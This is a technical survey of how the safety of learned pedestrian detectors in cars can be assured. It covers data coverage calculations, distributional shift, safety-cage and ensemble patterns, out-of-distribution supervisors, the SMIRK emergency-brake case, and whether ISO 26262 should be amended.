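IBM researcher Varshney put these worries into statistical terms in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), which defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when people know the probabilities of the outcomes. Under epistemic uncertainty, people know these probabilities only partly or not at all, because they lack knowledge they could in principle obtain.

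Machine learning starts from a formula for risk:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here h is the detector, X an image, Y its true label and L the loss. The function f is the probability density of the image and label pairs encountered on the road. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(h) is the probability that the detector gets an image wrong.

Developers do not know f, so they cannot calculate R(h). They minimise the empirical risk instead, which is the average loss over m labelled examples:

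R_emp(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The empirical risk approximates the true risk if the examples are drawn independently from the true distribution f and there are many of them relative to the complexity of the family of functions from which training selects h. As the number of examples m grows, the empirical risk then converges to the true risk for all functions in the family at once. Without this convergence, the function with the lowest empirical risk, which training selects, might be one that just happened to fit the sample. When m is small, developers can restrict the family or penalise complicated functions.

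Varshney argues that minimising this average deals with risk but not with epistemic uncertainty. One reason is that the examples may come from the wrong distribution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 2 per cent of people by day and 20 per cent at night. If 5 per cent of the test images are night scenes, the measured miss rate is 2.9 per cent. On a road where 30 per cent of encounters happen at night, the rate is 7.4 per cent. Developers who know the share of night driving can correct the estimate by giving night images more weight, but they cannot correct for differences they don't know about.

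Training examples drawn from the true distribution may still leave large regions of possible inputs empty because those inputs are improbable. The detector's outputs there depend entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the type of model and the way it learns. Two networks with the same test score may give different outputs for a person in a carnival costume, and neither output has any support in the data.

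Chance adds to the uncertainty, because each car encounters only a limited number of inputs. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred, and each car encounters 100 pedestrians for whom it must brake, about 8 per cent of the cars will miss three or more, assuming the misses are independent. The miss rate averaged over a million cars will be very close to 1 per cent, but that average does not protect the pedestrians in front of the cars that miss more.

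The usual loss function compares only the predicted label with the true one, so it penalizes missing a person 10 metres ahead as much as missing one on the far pavement. Varshney notes that the harm to people may also depend on the input x.

One of Varshney's proposed remedies resembles a safety factor in mechanical engineering. Let θ stand for what developers do not know, such as the share of night driving, and let R\*(θ) be the risk of the best possible model if they knew θ. They choose h to keep the largest value of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ) small, so that the detector is never much worse than it could have been. This protects against an unfavourable share of night driving, but only because developers have identified it as a variable. Other remedies are interpretable models and causal features, and Salay and Czarnecki cite Varshney for both in their requirements MLMS1 and MLFS1.

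The paper separates applications such as medical diagnosis, where errors are serious and predictions few, from applications such as choosing news stories for a website, where errors are minor and data plentiful. A pedestrian detector fits neither group, because its errors are serious but its developers may have millions of images. Plentiful data reduce uncertainty about ordinary scenes but not about rare ones. The follow-up paper, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), uses a criterion that suits the detector better, because the need to reduce uncertainty as well as risk depends only on whether errors are harmful.

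### Requirements for the data set

Salay and Czarnecki turned these concerns into process requirements. The starting point is the second half of their amended requirement 6.4.1ML, which adds a specification of the data to the partial specification of behaviour:

| Requirement | What developers must do | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1ML, second half | Specify what the training, validation and test data must contain | Require images of wheelchair users by day and at night |
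| 6.4.8ML, item d | Verify that the requirements adequately cover the input domain | Notice that nobody has mentioned dusk |
| MLDS1 | Collect the data | Send out cars with cameras |
| MLDS2 | Verify that the data comply with the data requirements | Count the wheelchair users in the night images |
| MLDS3 | Analyse and quantify the uncertainty in the data | Estimate sensor noise and differences between the training and test distributions |
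| MLVT1 | Specify how to divide the data into three sets | Keep all images of one person in the same set |
| MLTR1 | Analyse whether the training procedure is adequate | Compare the cameras used for training with those in the car |

MLDS2 is the easiest to check, but it cannot reveal an omission in the data requirements themselves. 6.4.8ML is meant to find such omissions, although Salay and Czarnecki do not define "adequate" coverage. MLDS3 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because developers can compare two sets of images they have, but the most important uncertainty is about images they do not have.

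The analysis under MLTR1 covers differences between the training and operating environments, distributional shift, the representation of safety in the loss function, and regularisation, which means techniques that keep a model from fitting peculiarities of its training set. Developers can use the loss function to respond to Varshney's point about harm to people, for example by penalising the model more heavily for failing to detect a person the closer that person is to the car.

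Salay and Czarnecki want the data to be "adequately representative", meaning that it sufficiently covers the input domain and that the coverage depends on risk, with dangerous inputs better represented so that the detector makes fewer errors on them. A set that meets the second condition is not representative in the statistical sense. If children running into the road make up 5 per cent of the images but a tiny fraction of real encounters, the error rate over the whole set no longer estimates the rate on the road. Such a set is useful for training, but in testing developers have to report the error rate for each class separately or weight the results by how often each class occurs on the road. Salay and Czarnecki use one data specification for the training, validation and test sets and do not discuss this difference.

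Rabe's 2026 doctoral project, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, separates the properties more clearly. Completeness means that the data cover the whole operational design domain. Sufficient support means that each scenario has a minimum number of data points. A third property is whether the distribution of the data represents the domain without bias. Rabe also finds that researchers still pay much less attention to managing data sets than to training and verifying models. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 has made data a safety artefact that needs to be versioned, traceable and representative.

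### Known and unknown unknowns

Salay and Czarnecki divide the examples missing from a data set into two groups. A known unknown is similar enough to a known example that software can derive its label. Every other missing example is an unknown unknown. For example, a program can add snow to an image of a pedestrian in clear weather and keep the label, because under the partial specification snow should not change the answer. They cite work that does this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Developers can sample the known unknowns this way, as long as the artificial snow resembles what a real camera records.

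The terms are a little misleading. The definition makes images of people on crutches unknown unknowns because developers cannot derive them from the images they have, even though the developers may know that these images are missing and only need to take them. Developers do not know what to photograph for a situation that nobody has thought of.

The report suggests exploring the unknown unknowns by simulating rare events and concentrating on edge cases near the boundary between pedestrians and everything else. It also mentions a proposal by Fridman and colleagues to run two autopilots in one vehicle and record situations where they disagree. This can find cases that one autopilot handles badly, but not a pedestrian whom both miss.

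Developers can also argue that safety-relevant cases are very likely to be either known or known unknowns, so errors on other cases do not affect safety. This argument depends on how often the car will meet a situation no one has described. Developers can count how often new kinds of situation appear on test drives, but a low count is weak evidence about situations too rare to appear on those drives.

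### How many images coverage takes

To measure coverage, engineers can apply the division into classes to several characteristics of the input at once and take samples from different combinations, as Salay and Czarnecki suggest. The following example is invented and comes from none of the papers. It uses six attributes of a scene with a pedestrian:

| Attribute | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night | 3 |
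| Weather | Clear, rain, snow, fog | 4 |
| Distance | Near, medium, far | 3 |
| Person | Adult on foot, child, wheelchair user, person pushing a bicycle | 4 |
| Visibility | Full, partly hidden, mostly hidden | 3 |
| Place | City street, country road, car park | 3 |

They give 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. Suppose developers want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detector misses at most 1 per cent of people in each. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, use a formula for the number of trials without a failure that this takes:

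n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

C is the confidence and R is the probability of success in one trial. They used it to calculate that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that they match the American fatality rate. For the detector, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, or about 300 images for each combination. Covering all 1,296 combinations would take 300 × 1,296 = 388,800 images without an error.

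This figure is a minimum, and Kalra and Paddock stress that theirs is too. A detector that misses 0.5 per cent of people, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting all 300 images right. If developers allow one error per combination, they need 473 images in each. The confidence level also applies to each combination separately. If the true rate were slightly above 1 per cent everywhere, about 64 combinations would pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident about all the combinations together, developers need roughly 1,000 images in each, or 1.3 million in total.

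The images must also be independent. A camera that records 20 images per second produces 300 of them in 15 seconds, but they show one person on one street. Developers would need 300 separate encounters with, for example, a mostly hidden wheelchair user on a country road in fog at night.

The six attributes do not include clothing. A detector could pass in every combination and still miss everyone wearing reflective strips if few test images show them. Adding a seventh attribute with two values would double the number of combinations to 777,600. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, list the factors they have found relevant to validating an autonomous vehicle, covering its surroundings, manoeuvres and handling of faults, and caution that any such list is unlikely to be complete. A network also may not treat all images within one combination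 alike. With a conventional program, engineers can often tell from the code which inputs it handles in the same way.

The example also treats all combinations as equally dangerous. If developers want a miss rate of 0.1 per cent for children, they need about 3,000 images in each of the 324 combinations with a child, and the total rises to about 1.26 million. These figures cover only the test images needed to check for missed people. Checking for false alarms and training the system require additional images.

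*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposed a target that needs fewer images and also accounts for importance. Experts give each value of a condition a weight, and the product of the weights determines how many images a combination needs. If "child" and "night" each have a weight of 3 and all other values have 1, developers need nine images of children at night for every image of an adult by day. Rules exclude impossible combinations. To limit the total, developers cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are almost 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs.

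The six attributes above have 166 pairs of values, and each image covers 15 of them, so even with 300 images for every pair, the minimum could be as low as 4,800 images. But those images support a weaker claim. They can show that the detector rarely misses children at night, averaged over the weather in the sample, even if it misses most children at night in rain. Pairwise coverage also requires people to label every image for all six attributes. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that a similar measure needs this kind of labelling.

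In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Strigini (2025) points out that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A learned detector and its inputs are both likely to change. In another message in the thread, a participant defends such best-case calculations because they expose claims that rest on far too little evidence, but finds it more realistic to ask how much the test driving adds to developers' existing confidence.

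### Distributional shift

From its first day on the road, a car may encounter data that differs from its training data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that may struggle in rain because its developers collected data only on sunny days. The difference can also grow slowly. Salay and Czarnecki mention a city whose appearance changes until the trained model is no longer valid there, and the Bosch safety case of 2017 has a sub-goal on the same problem.

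MLTR1 includes the handling of shift in an analysis of the training procedure. This is an awkward place for it because, during training, developers can vary the images and plan to retrain later but cannot measure a change that has not happened yet. MLTR1 does not make anyone responsible for looking for such changes after release.

### Cameras, filters and vehicle variants

A manufacturer can also cause a shift by putting the same detector in a different vehicle. Workshop participants in *Safely Entering the Deep* discussed a camera that detects animals, and thought its training images must match the camera's position, orientation and aperture, and even the city and country where the vehicle will drive. Since both car and truck makers took part, they asked how far they could reuse images from a car for a truck, or whether they should collect new ones from the truck's higher camera. They left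 this open. They considered training first on simulated images, then on public collections of street scenes, and finally on data from the region where the vehicle will operate. They also saw a need to measure how closely training data match the planned environment.

A network could come to depend on the height of the camera that recorded its training images. On a flat road, everything at the height of a level camera appears on the horizon. If a car's camera is 1.3 metres above the road, the horizon crosses every standing adult at about chest height, whatever the distance. From a truck's camera at 2.5 metres, the same adults appear entirely below the horizon. A network trained on the car's images may have learned to use a head above the horizon as a cue for a person, although no one intended it to. A network can also come to depend on image processing. If the training computers and the car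 use different filters, the network may rely on fine detail that the car's filter removes.

This dependence makes it hard to reuse safety evidence. With a conventional component, engineers can check whether the new vehicle meets the component's interface requirements, such as image size, format and rate. An image from a camera mounted higher can meet these requirements and still differ from everything in the training set. The interface description omits camera height because nobody knew that the network depended on it.

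If the team keeps the same network after changing the camera, it cannot assume that the old test results apply to the new inputs. Retraining the network on images from the new camera produces a different network from the one tested.

The ISO 26262 rule on test environments, to which MLTR1 refers, could help here. It requires developers who test a unit outside its target environment to analyse the differences and specify additional tests. For example, a team could record the same scenes with the old and new cameras and look for cases in which the detector's outputs differ. This comparison needs no labels, but it cannot reveal people whom the detector misses with both cameras. Three camera heights, two lenses and two filters make 12 variants. Repeating the test with 388,800 images for each variant would take almost 4.7 million images, so using the same camera, mounting height and filter in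 every model may be less work.

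## Safety mechanisms around a learned component

A trained detector will still sometimes miss a person, however many images developers collect. One response is to design the rest of the car so that the error does no harm. In *Safe automotive software*, Heckemann, Gesell and colleagues (2011) proposed such a design for complex driver assistance software in general. They expected that certifying this software under the forthcoming ISO 26262 would be very difficult or even impossible, so they proposed adding a safety cage that engineers could formally verify.

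According to *Safely Entering the Deep*, the cage monitors sensor input independently of the main function and distinguishes a valid area of operation from an invalid one that can lead to hazards. If the function is about to enter the invalid area, the cage triggers a safe action, such as an emergency stop or a switch to a reduced function.

### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which developers divide a safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop them to lower ASILs. Heckemann and colleagues wanted to use it to develop the complex function under ordinary quality management (QM) and the simple cage to a higher ASIL. For a pedestrian brake, the methods of Part 6 would then apply in full only to the cage, which is a conventional program.

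Both elements in an ASIL decomposition must address the same safety goal and have the same safe state, according to *Experience with ASIL Decomposition* (2011). *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) adds that each must be able to achieve the goal on its own, and that both keep the original ASIL if they are not sufficiently independent. Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows developers to split ASIL D into C and A, B and B, or D and QM, so a team that develops its detector under QM has to develop the cage to ASIL D.

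These conditions suit some safety goals better than others. To prevent needless braking, a cage can block the brake unless radar detects an object ahead, without having to recognize pedestrians. To ensure that the car brakes for pedestrians, the cage would have to find the ones the detector misses. It could instead brake for every obstacle, but some of that braking would be needless. No single default action protects against both hazards, because the safe action is to brake for one goal and not to brake for the other.

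### Five patterns

In 2017 Salay and colleagues thought it unlikely that more or better training data alone could make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL. They wanted the standard to require fault tolerance. Salay and Czarnecki followed this up in 2018 with five patterns for use while the car is driving:

| Pattern | Input | Decision rule | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | One image, which several models process | Combine their answers, for example by vote | A joint answer | The models may make the same errors |
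| Safety envelope | Sensor data for a programmed component and a learned one | Only the programmed component fulfils the safety requirement | Learned behaviour within programmed limits | Developers must be able to specify the safety requirement completely |
| Simplex | An image and the model's confidence in its answer | Use the answer if confidence is high, otherwise a cautious programmed rule | Pedestrian or no pedestrian | Confident errors pass |
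| Runtime check | The model's input and output | Compare them with the partial specification | The model's answer, or a switch to a safe state | The check finds only errors that the specification covers |
| Gated architecture | An image | Apply the partial specification first and use the model only for cases it leaves open | Pedestrian or no pedestrian | An error in the specification overrides the model |

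They also describe a sixth pattern, in which the car saves low-confidence cases so that developers can improve the data set later.

A runtime check or a gate for pedestrians can use little more than the height limit of 2.44 metres. A runtime check would flag a tall lamp post that the detector labelled as a pedestrian, while a gate would rule out the lamp post before the model processed it. Neither would help if the detector missed a wheelchair user.

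Salay and Czarnecki justify the gate by saying that the partial specification is guaranteed to be reliable where it applies, but elsewhere they say only that its conditions hold with high likelihood. If the program that measures height treats a person and the lamp post behind them as one tall object, the gate outputs "no pedestrian" and the model cannot correct the error.

The safety envelope has the most ambitious aim, which is to guarantee zero errors. In the report's example, a programmed component detects objects of any kind and sets limits on the driving, and the learned detector only improves the driving within those limits. Even if the programmed component is correct, it still depends on its sensor data.

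### When two detectors miss the same person

Ensembles help only if their members make different errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either reports one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 per cent of cases.

Now suppose that developers trained both detectors on the same images, which show no wheelchair users, and that both miss every wheelchair user. If wheelchair users make up 0.5 per cent of the pedestrians the car encounters, each detector must miss about 0.5 per cent of everyone else to reach the same overall rate of 1 per cent. Even if those other misses are independent, the share of pedestrians whom both detectors miss is

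0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.005,

or 0.5 per cent. That is 50 times the figure for independent errors.

Separate training data would not necessarily solve the problem, since some scenes are difficult for any camera-based detector. Suppose that 5 per cent of encounters happen at night and that each detector misses 15 per cent of pedestrians then and 0.26 per cent by day. The overall rate is again about 1 per cent. If the misses are independent within each kind of light, both detectors still miss

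0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² ≈ 0.0011,

or 0.11 per cent.

| Relation between the two detectors | Pedestrians whom both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 |
| Both are worse at night | 11 |
| Both lack wheelchair users in their training data | 50 |
| Identical copies | 100 |

The ensemble example in the 2018 report uses different types of model trained on the same data. If that data lacks people in wheelchairs, all the models may fail to recognize them. The report notes that developers can vary both the models and the training sets, as Salay and colleagues had recommended.

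If either of two detectors can trigger the brake, the car reacts to the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but nearly doubles the miss rate, to 1.99 per cent, if their errors are independent. A majority vote among three detectors reduces the miss rate to 0.03 per cent, again only if the errors are independent.

Developers therefore have to test the detectors together. They need about 30,000 independent encounters without a joint miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the joint miss rate is at most 0.01 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that a single detector's miss rate is at most 1 per cent takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss.

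### One uncertain detection in the simplex pattern

The simplex pattern relies on a model's confidence rather than on a second model. Suppose a man in a dark coat is standing at the kerb at dusk, and the system accepts the detector's output only if its confidence is at least 0.8. The detector classifies him as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.55, so the system discards this output and applies the programmed rule, which classifies any object under 2.44 metres tall as a pedestrian. The man is 1.8 metres tall, so the rule also classifies him as a pedestrian. The planning software then allows for unpredictable movement and slows the car.

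Salay and Czarnecki describe this case, in which the detector has already reported a pedestrian. The rule can only confirm that answer or reject it for a tall object. The rule contributes more to safety when the detector answers "no pedestrian" with low confidence, because it then corrects a miss. But it would also classify a waste bin as a pedestrian when the detector is unsure, and the report considers it unrealistic to apply such a cautious rule to every object.

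If the man wears reflective strips but the detector outputs "no pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.95, the system does not apply the rule. The benefit therefore depends on how many errors have low confidence. If a detector misses 100 people and reports high confidence in 40 of those cases, the pattern can correct at most 60.

A common measure of a model's confidence is the input's distance from the boundary at which the model's answer changes. Salay and Czarnecki warn that this measure is less reliable for rare inputs and suggest Bayesian learning to obtain a better one. *Safely Entering the Deep* describes work by Varshney and colleagues on classifiers that may decline to answer. To be safe, such a classifier must decline near the boundary and also wherever it has too few training examples, even far from the boundary. It therefore needs a measure of how familiar the input is.

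### Supervisors for unfamiliar images

Participants in the Swedish workshops strongly favoured a safety cage that would monitor the images entering the network and hand over to a "safe track" without machine learning if they differed too much from the training data. *Safely Entering the Deep* described deep learning as ready to detect such unfamiliar inputs. The same research project then tested this claim.

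Henriksson, Berger and colleagues call a monitor for a neural network a supervisor. Earlier studies had mostly tested one supervisor in one scenario with one metric, so their paper *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) set up a common framework with four datasets, six test cases and seven metrics. Henriksson and colleagues later compared three supervisors on four trained networks and argued that the SOTIF process should lead to a safety requirement for a supervisor.

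Each supervisor calculates an anomaly score, 1 minus the highest probability assigned to any class, and rejects an image if the score is above a threshold. The baseline supervisor uses the network's own probabilities. ODIN first rescales the outputs and slightly alters the image, which affects familiar and unfamiliar images differently. OpenMax compares the network's response with its responses to training images to estimate the probability that the image belongs to an unknown class.

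The team trained the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The unfamiliar inputs were 10,000 images each from Tiny ImageNet (another photograph collection), a set of house numbers, and random noise. The table shows the results for ODIN. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image receives a higher anomaly score than a familiar one. It is 100 per cent for a perfect supervisor and 50 per cent for guessing. The second figure is the share of familiar images that the supervisor rejects when its threshold is set to reject 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

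| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87% / 56% | 97% / 10% | 95% / 8% |
| VGG16 | 86% / 61% | 88% / 45% | 6% / 99.8% |
| WRN-28 | 89% / 48% | 84% / 42% | 99.8% / 0.5% |
| WRN-40 | 88% / 63% | 89% / 34% | 84% / 27% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a supervisor that rejected 95 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs also rejected about half or more of the familiar ones. A car with such a supervisor would hand over to its safe track much of the time. The high rejection rate arose partly because the two collections share some classes, so some photographs counted as unfamiliar were not. The team also tried a less strict threshold, which only had to restore the network's original accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, this still rejected 13 to 24 per cent of familiar images for most networks.

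With VGG16, the supervisor did far worse than chance at detecting random noise, because noise stimulated the network more strongly than the training images did. With WRN-28, it separated noise almost perfectly but had the lowest AUROC on house numbers. Good results on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore provide little evidence about another.

Henriksson and colleagues also tested versions of each network saved during training. A supervisor's AUROC could differ by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers between versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Poor settings cannot fully explain this, since the baseline supervisor has no settings and also varied. Developers who retrain a detector therefore have to test its supervisor again, even if the detector's accuracy has hardly changed.

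CIFAR-10 contains no road scenes, and classifying small photographs is easier than finding a person in a street, so the percentages do not apply to a car. The instability is still a reason to doubt that the technology was as ready as the project had assumed.

### SMIRK, an emergency brake with a safety cage

The project went on to build SMIRK, the emergency brake in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It operates only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its decision to brake has four steps:

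1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds if neither changes course or speed.
2. A YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine applies simple checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly. If the image passes, the car brakes at full power.

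The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned to do this on training images, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. SMIRK ignores the detector's result for objects closer than 10 metres, where the detector is highly unreliable. An object that has been rejected stays rejected.

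The cage can prevent braking but cannot start it. The team chose this design to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something other than a pedestrian. They judged that a driver could do nothing about ghost braking but could still brake for a pedestrian whom the system missed. This reasoning does not apply to a driverless car, because it has no driver to brake for the missed pedestrian.

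Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which were in the training data.

| Measure | Limit | Without anomaly detector | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
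| Sequences of five images with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the false-positive limit only with the cage, which rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false positives were distant children whom the network had located too inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right.

In return, misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. Over all distances, misses of the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the woman rose only from 74 to 87. The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the additional misses, probably because this figure looked least like the people in the training data. So the anomaly detector was rejecting unfamiliar people as well as unfamiliar objects. The total stayed well below the 7 per cent limit, which does not restrict how misses are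 distributed among different kinds of people.

The safety case concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. However, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of image sequences, which is within the 3 per cent limit used in the results but above the 1 per cent limit in the written requirement.

The team then tested the whole system in 38 scenarios selected to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for the shapes in the remaining 13 scenarios. Only four scenarios included the construction worker, too few to show how often the cage would prevent braking for him. Because rejection is permanent, a single rejected image could stop the car from braking for him at all.

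### The case against end-to-end learning

SMIRK's cage can check the pedestrian detector because the detector is a separate component with a defined output. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues trained a deep network to produce steering commands directly from sensor data, without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues advised in 2017 that ISO 26262 should not encourage this end-to-end approach, which some carmakers have since adopted.

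One argument against end-to-end networks starts from ISO 26262's definition of software architecture as a hierarchy of interacting components. This structure lets assessors understand a complex system piece by piece and lets engineers combine proofs about its parts. An end-to-end network has no units that a team could develop separately. Researchers may be able to identify parts of the trained network with distinct functions, but those parts emerge during training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data. A specification or test written for one of them may then refer to a part that no longer exists.

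The network's layers do not solve this problem, because engineers choose the layers but the ability to steer a car comes only from training. Salay and colleagues also cite research showing that end-to-end learning sometimes needs an exponentially larger training set than a system with a programmed architecture.

Even if retraining changes how a pedestrian detector works internally, its task and output stay the same, so engineers can still test it against the same requirement. This advantage shrinks as a learned component takes on more tasks. ISO 26262 calls for components of limited size, each with a coherent purpose, but Salay and colleagues note that assessors may be unable to judge how complex an opaque model is.

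Their objection concerns the assumptions of ISO 26262, and they offer no evidence that end-to-end systems crash more often. Some safety mechanisms would still work. For example, a safety cage could compare the steering command with obstacles that a separate radar detects. But if the car steers towards a pedestrian, engineers have no intermediate output to show whether the network failed to recognise the person or chose the wrong path around them.

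## Adapt ISO 26262 or write a new standard

Salay and colleagues presented their advice on end-to-end learning as one of several changes that ISO should make to ISO 26262. Some researchers doubted that changing the standard would be enough, while others wanted to use it as it stood. They disagreed about what an assessor should check a learning algorithm against, but nobody in the debate wanted to do without an assessment. Frtunikj and Fürst (2019), in *Engineering Safe Machine Learning for Automated Driving Systems*, wrote that a learning algorithm with safety-related tasks must undergo strict assessment before it goes into series production cars.

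### Amending ISO 26262

The best reason to keep ISO 26262 is that much of it doesn't concern program code. A pedestrian detector needs a hazard analysis, a safety goal, an ASIL and traceable requirements whether engineers program it or train it. The detector also exchanges data with conventional software, such as brake control software, and engineers who use a single standard for both don't have to translate requirements between two. Salay and Czarnecki saw a conflict between the need to innovate and the need to improve safety, and tried to resolve it one requirement at a time.

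Stating methods by their intent, as Salay and colleagues proposed, would also keep the standard current for longer. If Part 6 required a technique that reveals behaviour the tests have not exercised, developers could use branch coverage for the brake program and a different measure for the detector. ISO would not have to revise the table whenever researchers found a better measure.

An amendment to ISO 26262 has to wait for a new edition, and the latest edition dates from 2018. Until the next one, a manufacturer can adopt the proposed requirements voluntarily, but its suppliers and assessors don't have to accept them.

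### Writing new standards

In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg and colleagues wrote that they did not believe in "any quick fixes to patch ISO 26262" and concluded that new standards would probably be needed. A safety standard records best practice at the time of writing, so it always lags behind research, and the committee behind ISO 26262 did its work long before anyone planned to put deep networks in cars. Adding a few missing techniques would not be enough, because a network's behaviour comes from data, and an amended text would still organise development around readable code, with exceptions for networks.

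Their explanation of the lag also counts against their remedy. A new standard has to record accepted practice, and they found no agreement on how to develop safety-critical deep networks. They hoped to borrow practices from aerospace. Of the 64 papers in their literature review, 29 date from 2002 to 2007, when researchers were mostly working on neural networks for adaptive flight controllers. Another 25, mostly about cars, date from 2013 to 2016. One lesson from the earlier period, in a book that Taylor edited for a NASA-sponsored project in 2006, is that engineers must track versions of the training data, the network's layout and the learning algorithm. This applies equally to a pedestrian detector. But flight controllers work with measured quantities such as speed and angle, so experience with them helps less in specifying what a pedestrian looks like.

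Borg and colleagues did not want to start from scratch either. They recommended aligning the repeated cycles of training and testing with the V model. They did not yet know what the SOTIF document would contain when the journal accepted their paper, *Safely Entering the Deep*, on 13 December 2018, a few weeks before the document came out.

ISO eventually published a separate document on artificial intelligence, ISO/PAS 8800, but proposals to change ISO 26262 continued. Iyenghar (2025), in *Bridging Gaps in ISO 26262 for Testing Machine Learning (ML) Systems*, calls for an update that adds machine learning phases to the life cycle. The idea comes from joint work with Gracić and Pawelke of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, who recommend three phases: preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. Developers would test the output of each phase for properties such as robustness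 and interpretability. According to CARIAD, the concept is meant to close gaps in both ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, so at least some practitioners still see a need to amend ISO 26262.

### Working within the existing standards

A manufacturer with a detector to release next year cannot wait for an adapted ISO 26262 or a new standard. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) proposes using existing standards. The team, all from the certification company exida, argue that a dedicated standard would take much time, review and negotiation and might contradict the existing ones. Engineers have used ISO 26262 since 2011 and know its terms.

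Their approach relies on work products, the documents that ISO 26262 requires at the end of each step. For each affected work product, they describe what developers of a learned component should add, and they follow ISO/PAS 21448 in covering hazards that arise without a malfunction. Their invented example is a system that keeps a car in its lane on dry motorways, in daylight, at up to 120 km/h:

| Part of ISO 26262 | Work product | Entry in the example |
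|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hazard analysis | The car misjudges the lane because the model has not learned a new road pattern |
| 4 | Technical safety concept | Two different detectors use separate cameras, and a voter decides between their results |
| 4 | Safety analysis | The two networks have similar layouts and the same training data, so developers should replace one |
| 6 | Software safety requirements | Two people label each image, and a third labels a random 10 per cent again |
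| 6 | Dependent failure analysis | The second set of labels is a copy of the first, shifted by a constant amount |
| 6 | Final software test report | The data contain no motorways in winter, and the monitor does not recognise winter conditions |
| 4 | Safety validation report | The system does not recognise rain and lets the driver switch it on |

The copied labels are the best argument for this approach. ISO 26262 was not written with image labels in mind, but it requires developers to look for dependent failures, where one cause defeats two supposedly independent safeguards. Applying this old requirement to the data uncovers a problem specific to machine learning.

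Radlak and colleagues also want machine learning engineers involved from Part 3 onwards. Two different networks may each need their own graphics processor, but if the engineers join only at Part 6, the hardware may already be fixed and the car may have room for just one.

Nobody had tried the whole workflow. Radlak and colleagues say full validation would require developing a detector and its data set together from written requirements, testing them on the road and improving both. They thought this would take cooperation between the industry and universities, and called their work a preliminary proposal until a dedicated standard existed. Writing the data requirements is itself difficult. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten practitioners to begin identifying what makes it hard to specify training data and runtime monitors for critical applications.

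The workflow also does not specify how well the detector must perform. Radlak and colleagues put pass and fail criteria outside the scope of their paper, and their example requires only that the error in lane position stay below "the defined threshold". They defend the lack of detail by noting that ISO 26262 does not explain how to build safe data storage either, but engineers can build safe storage with established methods such as error-correcting codes. By contrast, Radlak and colleagues expect the software safety requirements for a learned detector to be among the hardest documents to write, because deep networks are still not understood well enough.

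### Starting from the risk

In 2017, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann proposed a safety case that starts from acceptable risk. Gauerhof later used the same criterion to decide when a function is sufficiently safe. Compliance with ISO 26262 is only one part of the argument, because it does not establish that a pedestrian detector recognises enough pedestrians.

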